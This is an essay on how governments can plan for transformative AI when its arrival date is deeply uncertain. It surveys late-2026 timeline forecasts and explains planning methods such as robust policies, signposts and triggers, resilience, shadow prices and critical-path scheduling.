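# Planning for transformative AI without a reliable date: binding constraints, robust policies and resilience

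## Planning for AI when nobody knows the date

Planning for transformative AI means choosing what to build, fund and regulate before anyone can reliably say when AI will transform the economy and society. This uncertainty affects ordinary budget decisions. For example, a ministry might have to decide this year whether to fund a centre that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's computers without human help. The centre needs secure laboratories, vetted staff and its own computers, and it takes four years to build. If the ministry approves the money in December 2026, the centre will open at the end of 2030.

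Whether that is too late or far too early depends on whom the ministry asks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, report that some leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI expect human-level systems within one to four years, while the median forecast in the latest large expert survey is 2047. If the company leaders are right, the centre will open after the systems it should have tested have arrived, but if the survey is right, the builders could start in 2043. The ministry can't avoid the problem by waiting for the forecasters to agree, because each year of waiting delays the opening by a year.

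### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI of any design that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Other sources set different thresholds, and the choice greatly affects the forecast date. The survey with the 2047 median asked about machines that outperform humans at every task. Its median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116.

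AGI could therefore exist for years before hospitals, courts and factories reorganise around it. But the testing centre becomes useful as soon as some system can do a particular dangerous thing, which may well happen before AGI on anyone's definition. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened members of Congress and security experts, who broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on one technological milestone. They grow as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research and planning.

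An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the best ones give a probability for each year. A point forecast gives only a single year, usually the median or the most likely one. It leaves out what the ministry most wants to know, which is the chance that this level of AI arrives before a building opens at the end of 2030. Two forecasters can both name 2040 as their median while one sees a 5% chance of arrival before 2031 and the other sees 30%.

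### Risk and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but it can estimate roughly how many in ten thousand will, and pooling them makes its total losses fairly predictable. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. The arrival of AGI is a nearly pure example, because it has never happened and so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it.

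Knight qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty by saying that it makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated decision. The person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and acts on it as on any other odds. So a minister who feels that the chance is 40% can use 40%. This is a serious objection to making too much of the distinction, and many decision theorists today defend it. But it applies only to a person acting on their own hunch, not to a cabinet whose members have several.

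*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that connect the forces shaping the future, the probabilities of key variables, or the value of different outcomes. A later, shorter definition keeps only the models and the probabilities, which are enough to make the timing of AI deeply uncertain. Because disagreement alone meets the definition, a cabinet may face deep uncertainty even when each member holds a precise probability.

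AI seems to qualify on both counts. Researchers dispute whether present methods can reach AGI at all, and Sarma and colleagues compare the field to a science that has not yet settled what counts as evidence. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Their review synthesises other people's work and adds no new measurements. Language models drafted most of its text, under human direction and checking. Still, if the disagreement is that deep, more data may not end it before the ministry has to choose.

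### Predict, then act

In most planning, analysts turn the evidence into a best estimate of the future, and planners pick the option that does best if that estimate is right. Someone may then check how much the choice would change if the estimate changed. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and grant that it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. For example, a town deciding how many primary-school places it will need in four years can start by counting the babies who live there now.

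Under deep uncertainty, the same procedure tends to end in deadlock or overconfidence. To illustrate the deadlock with invented numbers, suppose the testing centre costs 100 million and averts 300 million of damage if dangerous systems first appear while it is operating, but nothing otherwise. (This understates its value, since a centre that opens late could still test later systems.) The centre is then worth funding if the chance that dangerous systems first appear in that period is above one in three.

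Anna, an adviser who expects such systems in the 2030s, puts the chance at 60% and calculates an expected gain of 80 million. Boris thinks they are many decades away, puts the chance at 10%, and calculates an expected loss of 70 million. Both calculations are correct. If the ministry averages the two estimates, it gets 35% and narrowly decides to fund the centre. If it gives Boris's estimate 55% of the weight, it gets 32.5% and does not. The decision then depends entirely on whose forecast to believe, which the meeting could debate indefinitely. Clara, who expects dangerous systems within two years, also puts a low probability on the window, so the most and least worried people in the room both vote no.

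Politics makes this worse, because people who dislike a plan based on a forecast can attack the forecast instead, and AI timelines will always be open to attack. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same two dangers, gridlock and overconfidence, in the governance of advanced AI. Mengesha also points to a partial remedy for gridlock. Parties who cannot agree on how likely a harm is can still tell one another what they would do if it began.

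A ministry that tires of debating when transformative AI will arrive and adopts a single planning date becomes overconfident. Suppose it picks 2040 and schedules construction for 2036. If dangerous systems arrive in 2031, construction will start five years after they do, even though the plan was the best one available for 2040. In a set of slides on the subject, Lempert uses the term "misplaced concreteness" for the way a definite figure can blind the people who use it to surprise. In a well-known case, most forecasters for the Channel Tunnel between England and France left out low-cost airlines and the ferry companies' price cuts, and twenty years after its 1994 opening the tunnel still had not reached the passenger numbers they had predicted.

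A single convenient assumption can mislead planners as much as a wrong date. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether renewing the guarantee would save or cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on whether a future Congress would bail out uninsured owners after a large attack, which nobody could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing, and both concluded that the guarantee was expensive.

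RAND analysts instead ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors, with bailouts ranging from none to complete. The agencies had assumed no bailouts, though they could not forecast them, and according to Lempert and colleagues almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues promote the method, so readers may discount their view of how much they swayed the vote, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

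Using a whole probability distribution instead of a single date helps with overconfidence. It does little to resolve the deadlock, because the ministry still has to choose between Anna's distribution and Boris's.

### Four methods that do not start from a date

Planners in other fields have found ways to get further without settling the forecast, and four of them bear on AI.

A natural first step is to find the binding constraint, the limit that currently holds a result back the most. Only loosening that limit improves the result. If the country has only thirty people able to run dangerous-capability tests, a bigger building won't increase testing, so the ministry should begin by training testers. Planners can also look for the binding constraint on AI itself, which may be a shortage of chips, electricity or businesses able to use it. This approach is attractive because planners can often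 measure a constraint today, even though nobody can measure an arrival date.

Testing policies across futures reverses the usual order of analysis by starting with a proposed policy. The planner tests it against many plausible futures, often by computer, and looks for those in which it fails. The aim is a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is not the best in any of them. The ministry would ask what conditions would make the centre a mistake, then look for a version that would be a mistake in fewer futures.

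Suppose a small team in a borrowed laboratory costs 12 million and would avert 140 million of damage. With everyone's probabilities unchanged, Anna expects a gain of 72 million, a little less than the 80 million she expected from the full centre. Boris expects a gain of 2 million, whereas he expected the full centre to lose 70 million. Clara also likes the plan because the team can start within months. All three can sign without changing their minds about the future. Real choices will seldom work out this neatly, but the method is meant to help people reach agreements of this kind.

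Adapting on signals lets the ministry leave part of the decision until later. It watches indicators, called signposts, and sets in advance the value of each, called a trigger, at which a planned action or review begins. It might buy the land and train staff now, then start construction when an indicator reaches its trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest one trigger for rethinking longer timelines, which is the point when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own.

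Water planning offers some evidence that this is worth the trouble. When RAND tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan against 200 modelled futures, the plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of them. Keeping the same near-term actions, but adding a check every five years and corrections when the gap between supply and demand grew too wide, cut the failures to about 30. These are model results, and AI may give less warning than a water shortage does. A trigger that waits for certainty is likely to fire too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that by the time people properly understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. It compares intervening to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, while the information is still poor.

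Building resilience means preparing to withstand a shock, keep essential functions going, recover and learn. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better off after a cyberattack, whether it comes in 2027 or 2045 and whether or not an AI carried it out. Mengesha argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure, and that policies for advanced AI have neglected what happens after a failure. Two RAND papers make related arguments about national strategy. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be at the core of that strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open.

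The ministry needs to combine these methods because each leaves a gap. Identifying the constraints shows the ministry what to work on, but there may be several ways to do the work, and testing shows which of them holds up. Testing covers only the futures that somebody thought to include, so the ministry also needs signals that the world has left that range and the plan must change. Signals help only if there is time to act between the warning and the harm. Resilience is for harms that come with no usable warning, or that everybody missed. The ministry also has to revisit the constraints when a plan fails its tests, to find the limit responsible, and when a trigger fires, because a different constraint may now bind.

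Dates still matter, because a centre that takes four years to build is no use against something that arrives in two. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

The four methods come from different fields. The study of constraints comes from operations research and factory management, policy testing from long-range policy analysis, adaptive plans largely from water and flood management, and resilience from ecology, engineering and disaster planning. Even specialists in deep uncertainty fall into several schools with technical differences, though Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), a research blog, reported that practitioners increasingly borrow from more than one.

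AI policy has only recently begun to borrow methods for planning under deep uncertainty, and this work has no single founding text. Mengesha combines policy testing, signals and preparation for failure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for adaptive risk management and for rules that stay robust across several AI futures. A forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes using existing deep-uncertainty software to design AI policies. Much of the practical experience with these methods still comes from rivers, reservoirs and insurance, and it is unclear how well it transfers to AI. Mengesha cautions that AI harms often lack clear categories and that older safety regimes had decades to learn from their accidents.

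## What forecasts can and cannot tell a planner

A planner who doesn't rely on one date still needs to know what forecasters expect and how far to trust them. In October and November 2026, prominent forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2040 and beyond, and few were about the same milestone.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest timelines are for AI that can take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's members also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

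The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it would take at least most of a decade (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, told Patel he sees a one-in-three chance that, unless development slows, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

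Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is easier to achieve than outperforming the best expert in every field.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 27 debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI many times over without more computers or data. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, while Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the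 next three years.

Large surveys move much more slowly than this. The one with the 2047 median for machines that outperform people at every task came out in October 2025, but researchers answered it in 2023, so it shows what the field believed then. Even so, its forecasts were much earlier than those in the previous year's survey. The median for those machines moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

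The 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians is hard to believe. Employers would need time to deploy machines that did every job better and more cheaply, but they should not need a lifetime. Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer.

### Why a single year misleads

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's probability distribution, from earlier this year, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

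Transformative AI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now, so the probability curve for its arrival rises steeply, peaks early and then declines in a long tail. The peak comes well before the median, and neither date conveys the long tail. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

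People who follow the subject closely also confuse a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises the group's complaint that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* compared the old most likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated how much later the forecast had become. Sarma and colleagues may have made the same mistake when they wrote that Kokotajlo had moved from about 2027 to about 2030.

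Ord's own distribution is broader. It covers the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five.

The ministry needs that last number for its testing centre. Ord's full distribution gives roughly a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before a centre opening at the end of 2030, although his median alone would suggest the centre had seven years to spare. Kokotajlo's distribution gave about a 50% chance that expert-level AI would arrive before the centre opened, and his group has since moved its forecasts earlier. The centre is presumably even more likely to miss the first dangerous capability, which could come before either kind of AI.

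### How far to trust the methods

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that planners might use. They give high ratings to the growth of computing power for training AI, corporate investment in AI, and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, get a medium rating. Forecasts of specific years and of economic impact get low ratings. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, so even a highly rated signal may be poor at predicting a date.

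Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That trend is solid, but nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need. One influential family of models estimates the requirement by comparison with the human brain, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

Suppose a forecaster underestimates the computing power that transformative AI requires by a factor of a thousand. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the forecast will be a little over four years too early. If growth slows to 50% a year because money or electricity runs short, the same mistake will make the forecast 17 years too early.

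Investment doesn't independently confirm AI forecasts, because the firms that invest most also tend to make the boldest predictions. Large technology firms spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests that they believe their predictions, but some may be spending mainly because they fear that a rival will develop transformative AI first.

No forecast of AGI has reached its target date yet, and the record of older AI predictions is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Skilled general forecasters have good records on other subjects, and AI researchers know the technology, but there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group.

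Short-range forecasts can soon be checked against events, and the AI Futures Project has been unusually open about its own. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the change came from new measurements of how long the coding tasks that AI systems can complete would take a human.

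Another part was a judgement call. Kokotajlo had required reliable work on tasks that take a person three years, but lowered the requirement to one year because a new model was impressive. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo now estimated, this change brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt "somewhat more confident". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than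 a 4% chance.

A single event given a 4% chance may be bad luck, and METR's figure is uncertain, since its staff would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the forecast missed within three months, and the people who made it, who study the question full time, have not yet worked out what was wrong with the model. A planner should probably treat anyone's distribution, including theirs, as too narrow.

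It can even be hard to tell whether a forecast is coming true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. But by METR's estimate, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research is five months ahead of the same scenario.

Differing definitions make forecasts harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Their review describes the survey term "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways, once as machines that outperform people at every task and once as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Prediction platforms need questions that can eventually be settled, so they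 tend to pick narrower and easier targets, which leads to earlier predicted dates.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then adopted it as a roadmap, and firms worked to keep up for fear of falling behind. A forecast of imminent AGI can similarly hasten AGI by attracting money and talent. It can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and if their forecast persuades companies to do so, AGI may not arrive in 2027 and the forecast may look wrong.

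Some of the evidence in the RAND review is already out of date. When Sarma and colleagues wrote it, leading models were well below experts on research-level mathematics, and the automation of AI research was limited though increasing. They cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Patel notes that AI solved one in 88 hours this autumn. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Many of the forecasters missed this progress, so the review's criticism of their methods still stands.

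### What forecasts are good for

Forecasters have nevertheless been right to conclude that their previous dates were too late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI (on a definition easier to meet than most) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A government that followed only the direction of these revisions, not the dates themselves, would have started preparing earlier.

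Shorter-range forecasts have a similar record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Skilled general forecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

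Todd is also grading his own predictions, and 18 months of unusually fast progress would make optimists look accurate whatever their method. But Sarma and colleagues report the same pattern in an experiment from 2021 to 2023, in which general forecasters again underestimated AI's test scores by the most.

This success may not carry over to the questions that matter most to a ministry. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked a set of older predictions for 2026 and found that the technical ones had held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. Forecasters did well on capabilities by relying on trends, but there is no comparable trend for predicting how a parliament will react to mass layoffs. How much damage the testing centre could avert depends heavily on such non-technical developments.

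Forecasts also help a planner decide which futures deserve attention. Erdil is among the more cautious forecasters here, and still gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. No sensible government would ignore a one-in-five chance of such a large change. As Ord points out, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the future in which it stays quiet, even though experts find that future credible too. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier this year also left about a 10% chance that expert-level AI would arrive after 2050, so the ministry shouldn't choose a plan that fails if such AI takes decades to arrive.

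A good forecast also shows what evidence would change it. Erdil and Kokotajlo have narrowed their dispute to a fairly specific question about how far software can improve without more hardware. The ministry can watch for evidence on that question, which is more useful to it than having two rival dates.

### Is the disagreement going away?

If forecasters are converging, the ministry may not face deep uncertainty for much longer. Sarma and colleagues write that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on far more than expected, including that the difference between their probabilities was not huge.

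The disagreement is still large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose an emergency programme has the same invented costs and benefits as the testing centre, but can be ready by 2028 and pays off only if AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil's 20% is below the one-in-three chance needed to justify the programme, and Kokotajlo's figure of over 50% is well above it, so the ministry's decision again depends on whose forecast it accepts, as it did with Anna and Boris.

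Much of the recent movement in forecasts also comes from the METR report. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single influence on their revision, and Patel cites it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to the report, and wonders why they needed it when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote a day after the Christiano interview came out that the interview had added to reasons for shortening timelines again.

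These forecasters read, interview and quote one another. When ten of them change their forecasts after reading the same report, a planner learns much less than if ten separate investigations had reached the same answer. This also weakens the case for the high rating that Sarma and colleagues give to shifts in forecasts, because that rating depends partly on the methods being independent.

People also still disagree about how AI progress works. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, in which an AI that excels at AI research quickly comes to excel at everything else. They think this step may need data from other fields that is slow to collect, and nothing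 in METR's report should change their minds about that. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that a sudden explosion is the right thing to argue about.

The uncertainty is still deep because informed people disagree about both the model and the probabilities, but very early arrival is now much harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz concludes that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail when the crucial events come later and has no fallback.

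### From forecast to policy

Even good forecasts seldom change what governments do. Leicht (2025) argues in *Powerless Predictions* that this is because some people produce sophisticated forecasts and others lobby for laws, but hardly anyone works out what the forecasts imply for the lobbying. In 2023, for example, safety advocates pushed for rules based on thresholds of computing power used in training, but failed to allow for these thresholds becoming less precise as the technology changed. Leicht thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

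Leicht's remedy is for each group to bet on one narrow prediction and accept the risk of becoming irrelevant, which conflicts with the idea of a robust policy. Political opportunities in AI open suddenly, perhaps after a major misuse or a wave of layoffs, and close quickly. An organisation that has spent years building alliances with trade unions will be better prepared for layoffs than one that has hedged across every possibility. The field as a whole stays robust because different groups make different bets.

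This advice is reasonable for a campaign group, which can fail without doing much harm. But if a ministry bets on the wrong future, nobody else will build the testing centre. The ministry could still fund several outside groups with conflicting expectations and listen to whichever turns out to be prepared.

Sarma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that officials ignore forecasts because most don't tell them what their own choices would change. If the ministry hears of a 20% chance of a serious AI incident by 2032, it still doesn't know whether to build the centre. It would learn much more from a forecast that put the chance at 12% with the centre and 20% without it.

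## How to find the constraint that binds

The ministry can learn a good deal about what its own choices would change by studying what holds its testing back today.

### Shadow prices

Suppose the testing centre is already open and runs two kinds of test, each lasting a month. A cyber test, which checks whether an AI system can break into computers, occupies two testers and two racks of computers. A biology test occupies three testers, one rack and one secure laboratory. The centre has 30 testers, 18 racks and 10 laboratories, and the ministry values both kinds of test equally. If the centre runs x cyber tests and y biology tests a month, its problem is to maximise x + y within three limits:

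- testers: 2x + 3y ≤ 30
- racks: 2x + y ≤ 18
- laboratories: y ≤ 10

The best mix is six of each, for a total of 12 tests a month. This uses every tester and rack but leaves four laboratories empty.

The shadow price of a constraint is the gain from loosening it by one unit. With four more testers, the centre could run five cyber tests and eight biology tests, 13 in all, so each extra tester adds a quarter of a test a month. An extra rack happens to add the same amount. An extra laboratory adds nothing, so a minister who doubled the laboratory space would spend a lot of money and get no more tests.

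A shadow price leaves out what it costs to loosen the constraint. If a tester costs 200,000 a year and a rack costs 500,000, the ministry should hire testers first, even though their shadow prices are equal. A shadow price also holds only over a limited range. With 38 testers, the centre runs four cyber tests and ten biology tests, every laboratory is in use, and a 39th tester adds nothing. If the centre had 42 testers, an extra laboratory would add half a test a month.

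Some developing countries may have expanded schooling when something else was holding back growth. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) points out that by 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. A comparison of two countries can't prove much, and many schools taught very little. But even good schooling does little for growth if employers don't need the skills it provides.

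### Goldratt's five steps

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to factory management, built a routine around the same idea. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)* reproduces his 1990 wording. Managers identify the system's constraint, decide how to "exploit" it, subordinate everything else to that decision, and then "elevate" the constraint. Once they have broken it, they return to the first step.

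Exploiting a constraint means getting as much as possible out of it before paying for expensive upgrades, as Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* explains. Suppose each of the 30 testers spends one day in five on paperwork. If clerks took this over, the testers would have 25% more time for testing, equivalent to adding 7.5 testers. Each tester completes a quarter of a test a month, so the centre would run nearly two more tests a month without hiring more testers.

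The third step is often the hardest for managers to accept, because it can mean leaving people idle. If the centre's intake team can prepare 20 AI systems a month and the testers can handle 12, the other eight join a queue that somebody has to manage. The intake team should slow down, or spend its spare time on something that helps the testers. Flying Logic, which makes planning software, describes this step as asking how every other process can give the constraint what it needs.

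The ministry pays to train or recruit more testers only in the fourth step. It then has to look for the constraint again, because above 38 testers the constraint is the laboratories. Goldratt attached a warning to the last step: "do not allow inertia to cause a system constraint". For example, the centre might sensibly have adopted a rule of testing only the largest AI models while testers were scarce. If nobody repeals that rule once the new testers arrive, it becomes the constraint.

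The routine suits a factory, where one manager can order every department to adjust to the slowest machine. A ministry can't give that order to universities or AI companies, so it has to negotiate the third step for many constraints outside the ministry.

### The critical path

Before the centre opens, the ministry mostly wants to know how soon it can open. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method for solving such problems, which came from work at the chemical company du Pont.

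The planner first lists every job and what must finish before it can start, and only afterwards puts a duration on each. Kelley and Walker separated these tasks because planners who attempted both at once had to juggle hundreds of details in their heads. Working forwards through the list gives the earliest time at which each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs before it finishes. Working backwards from the completion date gives the latest time at which each job can finish without delaying the project. The difference shows how much slack, or float, a job has:

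float = latest finish − earliest start − duration

A job with no float is critical, and any delay to it delays the whole project. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from beginning to end, called the critical path.

In the ministry's case, parliament must first give the centre legal authority, which takes 18 months. The ministry can then build the secure facility (24 months) and hire staff (12 months) at the same time. Exercises take the final six months. Hiring can start in month 18 and need not finish until month 42, so it has 42 − 18 − 12 = 12 months of float. The other three jobs have none, and together they take 48 months.

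| Plan | Legal authority | Facility | Hiring | Exercises | Total months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 48 | – |
| Halve the hiring time | 18 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| Speed up legal authority | 6 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| Speed up the facility | 18 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| Speed up facility and hiring | 18 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 33 | 15 |

Halving the hiring time saves nothing, because the recruits just wait longer for their building. Cutting the time needed to get legal authority by 12 months, to six, saves all 12. Cutting the facility's construction time from 24 months to nine shortens construction by 15 months but saves only 12 overall, because hiring then takes longer than building.

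Once the facility and hiring each take 12 months, both hold up the project, and shortening only one saves no time. A ministry planner who tested the jobs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was causing the delay.

These are also shadow prices, measured in months. Each month cut from the facility's schedule shortens the project by a month until the facility takes 12 months, after which further cuts make no difference. In a later paper of the same name, Kelley (1961) set out the mathematics and treated the method as a special kind of linear program. The testers and racks example is a linear program too.

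Kelley and Walker also gave each job a normal duration and a faster "crash" duration, with a cost for each duration. Their procedure starts with every job at normal speed, then speeds up whichever critical jobs shorten the project most cheaply. As the project gets shorter, more jobs become critical, so each further month saved tends to cost more than the last.

A team of six engineers tried this on a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries, seven were critical, and du Pont's usual schedulers had missed three of those. The team calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, or four months early for 1% more in variable direct costs. Kelley and Walker thought that a manager under pressure to save four months would probably have rushed every job, at many times that cost.

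However, du Pont did not run the project on the team's schedule, so the test could not show that the savings were achievable. Kelley and Walker also acknowledged that the two free months might have come only from errors or padding in the original estimate.

The basic method ignores limits on staff. In one case, a schedule required 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and rescheduling the work for eight lengthened the critical path by about 20%. The testing centre would have the same problem if one small office had to vet both the builders and the recruits. Durations are also uncertain, so a centre with a 48-month critical path may take longer to complete.

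### Diagnosing an economy from its symptoms

Nobody can model a national economy, or a society adapting to AI, as completely as a project manager can list the tasks in a project. Planners therefore have to infer the binding constraint from outward signs, which development economists have been trying to do for two decades.

During the 1990s, several Latin American governments carried out long lists of market reforms and then grew disappointingly slowly. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argue that such lists often miss the constraint that matters. They treat each distortion in an economy as a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who would undertake it. The benefit of slightly reducing distortion j has two parts:

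benefit = λⱼ + side effects through all the other distortions

The multiplier λⱼ is the shadow price of that distortion, and it is zero if the constraint doesn't bind. Reducing one distortion can have harmful side effects. For example, if a country cuts its tariff on steel but keeps a high tariff on cars, car manufacturing becomes more profitable and more money flows into an industry that protection had already made too large.

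Governments can rarely predict these side effects. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend starting where λ is largest, since side effects are least likely to cancel out a large direct benefit. The largest distortion does not always have the largest λ. For example, a heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little damage in a country where hardly anyone wants to invest.

Their search begins with low private investment and an equation from a standard growth model:

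growth = σ[r(1 − τ) − ρ]

Here r is the return on capital, τ is the share of that return that investors expect to lose to taxes or expropriation, ρ is the cost of finance, and σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. Investment may be low because finance is expensive or because investors expect to keep too little of the return. Deciding between these two explanations is the first step in a decision tree.

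If finance is expensive, the analyst asks whether the cause is difficulty borrowing abroad, low domestic saving or inefficient banks. If returns are low, projects may produce little for anyone because of poor geography, bad infrastructure or a shortage of skills. Or they may produce plenty that investors can't keep, because of corruption, financial instability or rivals who copy a new business idea for free. In *Diagnostics before Prescription*, Rodrik (2010) says the analyst should ask at each step what signs the economy would show if a given constraint were the one that binds.

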